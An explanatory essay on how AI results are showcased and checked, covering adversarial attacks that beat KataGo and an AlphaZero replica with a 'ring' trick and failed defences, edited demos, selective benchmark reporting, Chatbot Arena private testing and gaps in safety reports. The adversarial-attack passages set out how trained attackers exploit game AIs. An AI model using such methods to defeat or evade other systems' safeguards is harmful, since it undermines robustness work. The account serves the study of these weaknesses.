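KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the trick was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new KataGo, it used a variation of the same trick to win 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was KataGo's own defence, after many more months of training. For the second, they alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they built a new Go program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer. Wu had suggested that KataGo's network misjudged large rings of stones because it judged groups by looking at small areas,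 and a transformer can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The table gives the win rates of new attackers against each defence.

| Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's extra training, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo's extra training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

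All of these attackers used some form of the ring trick. The vision transformer's failure makes Wu's explanation less likely and suggests the cause is something the programs have in common, perhaps that they learn by playing against themselves. Another attacker used a different trick to beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games, though KataGo searched only 512 positions per move. This attacker led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, and the rule against repeating a board position then stopped KataGo from recapturing.

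The defences made attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of its games against the program that had gone through nine rounds of training when that program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when the program searched 4,096. Each defence also worked well against the attacks it had trained on. But a new attacker could usually find another version of the trick, often with a small fraction of the computing power used to train the defended program. Tseng and colleagues still think a defence might succeed if it trained against a large enough variety of attacks.

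### The test that nobody could run on AlphaGo

Nobody outside DeepMind could run these experiments on AlphaGo. Training an adversary takes a very large number of games against a copy of the target, and DeepMind never released one. A simpler test, in which a person plays the ring trick by hand, requires only an ordinary game, but AlphaGo had stopped playing five years before anyone discovered the trick.

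AlphaGo probably had a similar weakness, since programs built on its successors' design did. DeepMind's researchers could have looked for it. Timbers and others, including three of AlphaZero's developers, trained an attacker against a private replica of AlphaZero, in work cited by Wang and colleagues. The attacker won 90% of games when the replica did not search and 65% when it searched 800 positions per move.

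More matches like the one against Ke Jie would probably have added to AlphaGo's winning record without exposing the problem. Professionals and amateurs used KataGo for about three years with full access to the program, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none exploited either weakness before the researchers trained a program to look for one. Outsiders needed a copy they could attack in order to find the weakness.

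## Edited demonstrations and selected scores, 2018–2025

Between 2018 and 2025, developers increasingly introduced their systems with recordings and test scores instead of public matches, so they could see the result before deciding what to publish.

### Duplex and the Gemini video

On 8 May 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played two phone calls to an audience of software developers. In one, a system called Duplex booked a haircut, saying "um" and "mm-hmm" in a convincing voice, and the woman at the salon did not seem to realise she was talking to a computer. Pichai said the salon was real.

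The news site Axios noticed that the people who answered Google's recorded Duplex calls did not name their businesses or ask for the customer's phone number, and that there was little background noise. It asked which businesses they were and whether Google had edited the recordings, even just to cut out the names, but Google would not answer either question. The following month, Google let journalists answer Duplex calls in restaurants, where the system introduced itself as automated. These calls made it very unlikely that Google had faked Duplex's ability to hold such conversations.

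The recordings did not show how often Duplex needed human help. On the day of the demonstration, Google's engineers wrote in a blog post that Duplex passed difficult calls to human operators, but they gave no figures. A year later, Google told the *New York Times* that people placed about 25% of the calls and stepped in during about 15% of the calls that Duplex began. People were therefore involved in about 36% of all calls.

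Google's December 2023 video *Hands-on with Gemini* was more misleading. It seemed to show the company's new model, Gemini, watching a man draw and move objects, and chatting with him as he did so. In a note under the video, Google said it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers, but did not mention that there had been no spoken conversation. Google told Bloomberg that its staff had given the model still frames from the footage and typed their questions.

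Some of the typed prompts also gave Gemini more help than the spoken questions in the video. In the video, Gemini is shown a hand making three gestures and identifies rock, paper, scissors. Google's blog post about making the video showed that the model had received pictures of all three gestures together, with a hint that they belonged to a game. Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, replied to critics that the prompts and outputs were real and that the video illustrated what developers might build. That defence would have worked if the video had been labelled as an illustration, but viewers in 2023 took it for a description of the current model. Google did later offer a version of Gemini that could discuss live video from a phone's camera, as the video had predicted.

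Google also chose a flattering comparison for the same launch. It advertised a score of 90.0% for Gemini Ultra on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, against 86.4% for GPT-4. Gemini had worked through each question 32 times and usually given its most common answer, while GPT-4 had answered once after seeing five examples. Google's technical report included scores for both models under each method. Gemini led by 90.0% to 87.3% with 32 attempts per question, but GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7% with one attempt.

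### GPT-2 and AlphaFold 3

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage in the same style, but released only a small version. The company said people might use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Critics suspected a publicity stunt. Yet OpenAI was unusually open about how it picked its examples. It noted that the best-known one, a news story about English-speaking unicorns, had taken ten tries, and it estimated that the model wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects.

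OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November 2019, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Two Brown University graduates had already published their own model of the same size in August, built with about $50,000 of cloud computing. People who used OpenAI's full model found that it wrote about as well as the company had said. OpenAI's warning is harder to assess, because a lack of misuse while it was withholding the model could mean that the precaution worked. But the graduates' model had been available for more than two months without any visible wave of fake news, which suggests that OpenAI had overestimated the immediate danger.

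Google DeepMind had a commercial reason for withholding the code for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes that proteins form with DNA, drugs and other molecules. *Nature* published the paper in May 2024 without the code, although the journal's policy normally requires authors to share it. Researchers could run a limited number of predictions a day on a website, but could not submit most drug-like molecules. DeepMind said it had to balance access for scientists against the interests of Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that develops drugs. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest. Roland Dunbrack, who had reviewed the paper for *Nature*, said he had asked for the code and not received it.

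DeepMind released the code that November and gave academics the trained weights on request. By then, other groups had built similar programs from the published description. In 2025 Peter Škrinjar and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 and three of these programs on predicting how drug-like molecules attach to proteins. All four did much worse on cases unlike their training data. Drug researchers could now see where to distrust the predictions, which they could not have learned from the average scores in DeepMind's paper. The results did not refute DeepMind's claim to have beaten older methods.

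### The two versions of o3

OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 with high scores on two difficult tests. In April 2025 it released a model called o3, which scored much lower when outside evaluators tested it.

| Test | Preview, December 2024 | Released o3, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 76%, or 88% with more computing | 41% (low setting), 53% (medium setting) |
| FrontierMath | 25.2% | about 10% |

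In each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, the test-taker must work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The nonprofit that runs the test verified the December scores on 100 unpublished puzzles, so there is little doubt that the preview model achieved them. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a paper introducing a harder version of the test, gives an estimated cost of $200 a puzzle for the lower score and $20,000 for the higher one. At that rate, the 88% run cost about $2 million.

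ARC Prize Foundation's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the differences between the preview and the released product, which OpenAI confirmed were different models. OpenAI had adjusted the released model for chat and other products, and customers could not buy as much computing per question as the preview had used. OpenAI had also included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in the preview's training. This was legitimate, since the test includes public puzzles for that purpose and the 100 puzzles behind the score were not among them, but OpenAI had not trained the released model directly on the dataset.

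Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each difference contributed. That would require running the preview with less computing power, or the released model with more, and OpenAI never released the preview. The Foundation tried the released model at its highest setting, but it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, or about 30 puzzles. The Foundation kept the 82% score off its leaderboard because answers to the easier puzzles tended to come back first. The score on the full set could have been anywhere from about 30% to 93%, depending on the 63 unanswered puzzles.

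FrontierMath, made by the research institute Epoch AI, is a collection of original mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours to solve. OpenAI announced a score of 25.2% for o3, while earlier models had scored below 2%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reports that Epoch AI published its own results for the released model on 18 April 2025. Epoch AI's figure was 10%. TechCrunch pointed out that OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure, close to 10%, for a run with less computing. The 25% that most people remembered came from the run with more computing.

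Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three reasons for such gaps. OpenAI may have used a better test setup or more computing, and it tested on an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because the gap is about four times its standard error. The change of problems is also unlikely to explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on the old set means about 45 correct answers. If the new set kept all the old problems, those 45 answers would give 15.5% even if the model failed every added problem. At least part of the gap therefore probably came from the model, the setup or the computing.

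Epoch AI's test may also have been too strict. In November 2025, Epoch AI let models process ten times as much text per problem because newer models kept reaching the old limit, which might have held back o3 too. A similar disagreement arose over a smaller model, o3-mini, for which OpenAI had reported 32%. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch AI's comment at the time: "We lack full insight into their methods."

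Both o3 scores also came from a faulty test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 revision that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Models have since improved so much that the 2024 scores are only of historical interest. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main part of the revised test and 88% on the hardest part. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the ARC series, though only with a particular test setup.

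### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. The public learned this on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced its record score on the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* says more than 60 mathematicians created the problems. Many had not known who the sponsor was, and a contractor complained on their behalf in the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*.

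Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 that Epoch AI was still preparing to set aside for independent tests. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November launch but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract had allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch AI accepted that it should have done so more consistently.

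Meyer (2025) reported in *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. The psychologist Gary Marcus told Meyer's colleague that OpenAI had staged the presentation to seem closer to human-level AI than it was. He wanted to know whether the company had trained on the problems, even indirectly. OpenAI staff later denied that the data had guided o3's development. The timing partly supports their denial, because Epoch AI had started collecting problems only a few months before the announcement.

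Branford and Kraft (2026) go too far when they argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that OpenAI's arrangement with Epoch AI "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". Somebody has to pay for expensive tests, and Epoch AI remained free to publish poor results for OpenAI's models, as it did in April. The lower score isn't evidence of cheating either, since it came from a different model tested under different conditions. The harm came from the late disclosure. In December, readers thought OpenAI had done well on a test it had no part in, when it owned the problems, held most of the answers and had run the test itself. OpenAI could easily have said so in the announcement and promised in writing not to train on the data.

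### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply. LMArena, which runs the site, turns these battles into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model *i* a strength π*ᵢ* and sets the probability that it beats model *j* at π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*). The published scores use the same scale as Elo ratings in chess, so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of battles.

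Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 and advertised an Arena score of 1417 for one of them, Maverick, which was enough for second place. Meta said in small print that the score belonged to an experimental version optimised for conversation, which developers could not download. When LMArena tested the version they could download, it came 32nd. *Nobody's perfect OpenAI o3 o4 reasoning models have some kinks*, a news article from that month, reports that Meta acknowledged the mismatch. Branford and Kraft quote an interview published in January 2026 in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests.

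Later that April, Singh, Nan and colleagues showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had tried many more versions. They combined data from several sources on about two million battles and 243 models from 42 developers, between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they collected about 5,800 battles from the live site between January and March 2025, including the models' replies about their identity. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before the Llama 4 launch and ten from Google. Another 16 on the Arena's separate image leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. They found no private variants from universities.

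Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models competed on the Arena, and they said so in the paper. LMArena disputed several of their conclusions but did not dispute the count.

Private testing allowed best-of-n selection because developers did not have to publish every variant's score. Singh and colleagues simulated this selection by generating votes for a family of variants whose true scores averaged 1200. In one simulation, a weaker family overtook a stronger one because its developer could choose among several variants, while the stronger family's developer submitted only one.

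The researchers give inconsistent estimates of the advantage from selection: about 50 points for 20 variants in one place, and about 100 points for ten in another. Under the same assumptions, more variants cannot produce a smaller expected gain. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the first estimate implies a standard deviation of about 27 points and the second about 65. The simulations show that selection helps, but the size of the gain depends on the spread of scores, which the researchers had to assume.

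They also submitted their own models to the live Arena. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped. They overlapped widely, and chance could easily produce a 17-point gap between scores that uncertain. But a developer that publishes only the higher score still benefits from that chance. The 38-point gap between the larger models is harder to attribute to chance, since a gap that big would occur only about 3% of the time if the versions were equally good. However, the researchers may have picked this pair because its scores were far apart.

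LMArena estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is plausible if luck is the only difference between variants. A score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of roughly 6 points, so the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high on average. LMArena argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that a good test should help developers find their best model.

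Picking the variant that Arena visitors like most produces a better model in the sense that those visitors prefer it, but they are not typical of all users, and Meta did not release the variant it had advertised. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that LMArena's first replies did not address the cherry-picking. He added that the unpublished scores would have helped people judge how well companies were building models.

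LMArena also said that new votes quickly remove the effect of lucky selection. But the error shrinks only in inverse proportion to the total number of votes. If a model's score is 10 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 will on average leave it 5 points too high, and reducing the error to 1 point takes 27,000 new votes. LMArena had been publishing scores once a model had 2,000 votes, including votes from private testing. A developer could therefore announce a launch-day score based entirely on votes cast before it chose the model.

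### Unequal access to Arena data

Private testing also gave companies more data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google's models had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. On some days, the Arena chose a single Google or OpenAI model for up to 34% of battles, while the highest rate for the small company Reka was 3.3%.

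To find out whether such data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small model with different amounts of it. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from the Arena, and used another language model to judge the answers.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
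| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model more than doubled its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of Arena-style questions, without improving on MMLU. LMArena replied that the result doesn't show what would happen on the Arena, because ArenaHard is a fixed list with no human voters. That is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but questions also recur on the live site. About 7.3% of the questions that Cohere's models received there in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January, so a company with last month's questions has an advantage.

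The researchers also found that the Arena had almost stopped using 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the scores of the models that remain. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model before the second kind became common changed the ranking of the others, because the Bradley–Terry model treats old and new battles as equivalent even though the mix of tasks had changed.

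LMArena said the paper understated the share of open models by leaving out those with downloadable weights, such as Llama. The paper does count these, but separately from fully open-source models. Together, the two groups had 38.6% of the data, close to LMArena's figure of 40.9%. LMArena also denied having a secret policy. It had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, any developer could submit several variants, and it had tested nine for Cohere since January. The practice was evidently still not widely known, because LMArena promised to state explicitly that all developers could test several variants.

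Singh and colleagues wanted the Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena said it would also label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release. It did not agree to publish the other variants' scores, so readers would know that the developer had tested many variants but not how the rejected ones had scored.

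### Two gold medals in mathematics

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Both used unreleased models that wrote proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. Each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
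|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 19 July | 21 July |
| Graders | three former medallists chosen by OpenAI | the Olympiad's official graders |
| Model | experimental reasoning model | advanced version of Gemini Deep Think |
| Access afterwards | none for months | a few mathematicians; subscribers got a faster, weaker version on 1 August |

OpenAI announced its result just after the closing ceremony. The organisers had reportedly asked AI companies to wait a week so that the students could enjoy the attention. OpenAI said it had not heard this request because it had not formally taken part, and that it had waited until after the ceremony, as one organiser had asked. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said his company had waited to announce its result until official graders had checked its proofs and the Olympiad had given permission.

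Official grading made DeepMind's score more credible than OpenAI's on the first day. The difference mattered less afterwards, because OpenAI published its proofs and any mathematician could check them. Neither the grading nor the publication showed how the companies had obtained their proofs. The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisers could not verify what methods or how much computing power had been used, whether people had helped, or whether the results were repeatable. DeepMind disclosed that it had given its model good solutions to earlier problems and general advice on approaching Olympiad questions.

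Terence Tao, a mathematician and former gold medallist, illustrated the problem with an imaginary human team. Its leader could give the students several days, let them work together, submit only their best attempt, and quietly withdraw if they had nothing good to submit. Such a team might win gold even if no member could earn a bronze medal under normal rules. Tao was not accusing either company of doing this. But outsiders would have heard nothing if OpenAI's model had failed, so they could not tell how many failed attempts elsewhere had gone unreported.

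Public models were much weaker at the time. MathArena, a testing project at ETH Zurich, gave the same problems to several of them, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13 points, below the 19 needed for a bronze medal. The two announcements were therefore good evidence of what the laboratories could do in private, but not of what their customers could do that summer.

### Ten Erdős problems that already had solutions

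The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems when he died in 1996. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Manchester, keeps a website that records which are still open. On 17 October 2025 Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's work on science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved ten of these problems and made progress on eleven others.

GPT-5 had found papers in which mathematicians had already solved the Erdős problems in Weil's post. Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post and said he had misunderstood his colleagues' work. Hassabis called the episode embarrassing.

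Sébastien Bubeck, one of the OpenAI researchers involved, acknowledged that the model had found existing solutions and argued that this was useful in itself. He had a good case, because old papers may use different terminology or be in another language, and a specialist who maintained a list of these problems had missed the solutions. Weil would have been right if he had claimed only that GPT-5 was good at searching the literature.

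The correction took about two days because Bloom's list was public and he could recognise the papers. The correction did not show that AI was unable to solve such problems, as research results in 2026 made clear. Epoch AI's *AI in math* includes the September 2026 announcement of a new test, FrontierMath Erdős. Bloom selected its 68 significant problems, which were still open in August.

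## What developers leave out of their safety reports, 2023–2026

Outsiders can rarely check a developer's safety tests as easily as Thomas Bloom checked OpenAI's claim about the Erdős problems. The developer chooses the test, runs it on a model that few others have seen, and decides what to publish. It usually publishes in a *system card* (or model card), a document describing a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Readers have to interpret any omissions themselves.

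### When silence is bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news, and that sellers will therefore disclose everything. Suppose a safety test gives each company's model a score between 0 and 1, with every score equally likely and higher scores meaning safer models. A company may publish its score or stay silent, but it can't lie. If only companies with scores above 0.9 publish, the silent ones average 0.45, and sensible readers will assume that score for each of them. A company that scored 0.6 then looks better if it publishes. Once every company above 0.45 has published, the average among the silent companies falls to 0.225, so a company that scored 0.3 has a reason to publish too. This process, which economists call *unravelling*, continues until only a company with the lowest possible score has nothing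 to gain by publishing.

In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, slides for a Stanford course, Smith makes the same argument about students' grades, then explains two models in which it fails. In Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, a company loses something by publishing, for example because it helps competitors. Suppose the loss is worth 0.1 on the test's scale. A company at the cut-off *T* gets *T* − 0.1 if it publishes and *T*/2, the average of all the scores below it, if it doesn't. The two are equal when *T* is 0.2, so companies hide anything lower. The cut-off is twice the loss, so nobody publishes if the loss is 0.5 or more.

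In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Ronald Dye (1985) argued that managers keep quiet even about information whose release would not affect their company's future earnings because outsiders may not know whether they have any information to release. A company that withholds a bad result can therefore look like one that never ran the test.

Suppose half of all companies have a result, and those with scores below *T* hide it. The silent group includes the half with no result, whose models average 0.5. It also includes a further 0.5 × *T* of all companies, which are hiding results that average *T*/2. The average for the whole silent group is therefore

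(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5*T* × *T*/2) / (0.5 + 0.5*T*)

A company that scored exactly *T* looks the same whether it publishes or not, so this average must equal *T*. That gives *T*² + 2*T* − 1 = 0, so *T* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. More generally, if a company has a result with probability *q*, the cut-off is *s*/(1 + *s*), where *s* = √(1 − *q*).

| Chance that a company has a result | It hides scores below | Share of silent companies that are hiding a result |
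|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

In the top row, a company with a score of 0.05 gets the same credit as one with 0.41. This hurts companies that never ran the test, because readers mark them down from 0.5 to 0.41, and to 0.24 in the second row. As outsiders become more certain that results exist, a company with a result becomes less likely to hide it, but outsiders become more suspicious of the companies that still stay silent.

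Outsiders therefore benefit from knowing which tests a developer has run, even without the scores. A later paper, Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, supports this with a model in which a firm withholds information that falls below a cut-off, and the cut-off is lower when investors are more likely to know whether the firm has information. Even if a developer published only a list of its completed safety tests, it would find it harder to leave out the bad results afterwards.

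These models assume that everyone agrees on which results are good, which isn't always true for AI. A high score on a test of hacking ability is bad news for a regulator, but it may impress a customer who wants a capable model.

### GPT-4 and the late reports of 2025

In Verrecchia's model, a company gains nothing from disclosure on average, because readers who reward its good results also draw the right conclusion when it withholds results. Since publishing still has a cost, Smith notes that the company would do better if it could commit to never disclosing anything. A blanket policy also prevents readers from inferring much from any one omission.

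OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training methods, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) used OpenAI as an example of the industry becoming less open. OpenAI was more open about the model's risks, and published a long system card with GPT-4 that included harmful answers from an early version.

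In 2025, several developers published safety reports late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March with a table of test scores that compared it favourably with its rivals, but published a short model card only about three weeks later. Google said it had considered the release experimental. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the delay drew scrutiny from British lawmakers because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and said the model was not advanced enough to need one. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August.

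OpenAI's reason is defensible if a model has no abilities beyond those the company has already tested, but readers have to trust the company on that. Google's reason is weaker because members of the public were using the "experimental" model, and the company had been ready to publish its capability scores on the first day.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have tried to measure such omissions systematically. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Its 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point, cover how a company built its flagship model, the model itself, and how people use it. For the 2025 edition, two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator and agreed 89% of the time. They discussed their disagreements,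 then sent the scores to the companies, which could object or disclose more.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

For the first edition of the index, the researchers searched for public documents themselves. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators, but the researchers asked companies to submit reports. Companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which accounts for much of the rise in the average score.

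The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and made some of the others stricter. A company could once earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but it now had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have. The index also scored four companies for the first time, and all four finished in the bottom half. An average of 41 on the new indicators could represent the same openness as a higher score on the old ones.

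Other evidence suggests more strongly that the companies themselves became less open. In 2024, 14 of the 19 developers the researchers contacted submitted reports. In 2025 only seven of 23 did, and the researchers had to compile reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously reported. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported its computing, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. The new questions alone probably don't explain such large drops, since Amazon lost only two points and Google six.

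IBM got a record transparency score of 95. Wan and colleagues infer from the wide range of scores that openness depends mostly on how much each company values it. IBM's example does show that a company can answer nearly all the questions and stay in business. But its flagship model was fairly small and cost about $10 million to build, so rivals had little to gain from the details. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had more to protect, and all three scored in the middle.

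The Index is most useful here for comparing what companies say about capabilities with what they say about risks.

| What the company disclosed in 2025 | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Which outside parties it contracted to test risks | 5 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards worked | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its capability tests | 2 |
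| Code and prompts for repeating its risk tests | 1 |
| How far its training data overlapped with its tests | 0 |

Three times as many companies reported capability tests at release as reported risk tests. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because capability scores help sell a model, while risk results could be used in lawsuits. The last row matters for showcase results too, because a model's training data may have included the test answers. No company published enough for readers to judge how often that had happened.

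The December 2025 edition is the latest. A different survey, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), looks at what companies disclose after release. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, reviewed more than 150 documents from 13 organisations. It found that the public now has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs. It judged that the leading organisations had made moderate progress since 2025 on reporting incidents and breaches of usage policies, and that the rest had made only limited progress. Companies report the child sexual abuse material they find, for example, but the public doesn't know how common other kinds of misuse are. Partnership on AI also warns that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly direct companies to share information in private. That may be enough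 for a regulator, but it doesn't let anyone else work out how common the harms reported in the news are.

### Test results without a safety argument

A company can earn points on the Index for publishing risk tests even if the tests do not support its conclusions. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website tracking AI companies' safety practices, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish scores and then declare their models safe without explaining how the scores support that conclusion.

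Stein-Perlman's clearest example is OpenAI's o3. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving beginners real help with making known biological threats, an ability it classed as high-risk. It therefore had to show that o3 had not yet reached that level. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI said the test was close to its useful limit. On the other three, by his account, o3 matched or clearly beat the human experts.

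A test can rule out a dangerous ability if a model fails it and a dangerous model would pass. If the model passes, the developer needs another reason to argue that it is safe. OpenAI might have argued, for instance, that answering written questions about an experiment is much easier than guiding a beginner through it in a real laboratory. That may well have been true of o3. But OpenAI did not explain why o3 fell below the threshold, or what score would have convinced it otherwise.

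Stein-Perlman found similar gaps in the other reports. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests about biological and other weapons without saying how people did on them. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which it thought might be dangerous, but a less capable model could still be dangerous. When discussing an earlier model, Anthropic had also said it no longer thought one biology test could rule out danger. It then reported Claude 4's results on that test without repeating the warning.

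He also complained that companies underestimate what their models can do by withholding useful tools or allowing only one attempt in tests. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. It later recalculated the score to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72.

Giving a model more attempts at a test raises its chance of passing, which makes it look more capable in a showcase and more dangerous in a safety report. A developer that wants to reassure the public can therefore run each safety test only once. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task 10% of the time will usually fail a single test, but it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, and a criminal who can recognise success may need only one success. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in any of ten tries, partly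 because it expected a 10% success rate to be easy to improve. By 2025 it was allowing one attempt on its AI research tasks.

Stein-Perlman admits that he picked his examples of weak testing because they were bad, and says a systematic comparison is impossible because companies disclose too little. In one example, outside researchers repeated a set of Meta's hacking tests with a better set-up, and the success rate rose from 5% to 100%. He adds that Meta's model was not in fact dangerous, so the company's conclusion was right even though its test couldn't support it.

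Readers of Stein-Perlman's post raised some fair objections. One defended the companies' high thresholds, arguing that tests overstate models' abilities. Test questions are short, while real projects require long memory and learning on the job, so a model may match experts on tests and be much less useful in practice. On that view the companies were probably right about the danger, though the reader agreed that Anthropic should have explained its reasoning. Another asked who decides what counts as a good test. Stein-Perlman doubted that test results had much influence on what companies did. If he is right, better reports would inform outsiders but might not change any release.

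As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology when it released the model in July 2025, and it described the safeguards it had added. In August, Stein-Perlman wrote a follow-up post on how companies had begun to base their safety claims on safeguards. A company that assumes its model could be dangerous has to show that its safeguards work, rather than argue from ambiguous scores that the model isn't dangerous. Only three of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index had published tests of their safeguards.

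System cards also became more common and much longer. Free Systems' *Model Cards* compares 28 of them from nine developers, including xAI and the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek. It puts the card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at 28,000 words. The extra length makes outright omission less likely, but Stein-Perlman mainly complained about missing reasoning, which a company could supply in a page.

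### Publication limits at Google DeepMind

Companies also control what their researchers may publish elsewhere. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months, and authors had to persuade more colleagues before they could publish. Some researchers said the company was reluctant to release papers that made Gemini look worse than its rivals. Google DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

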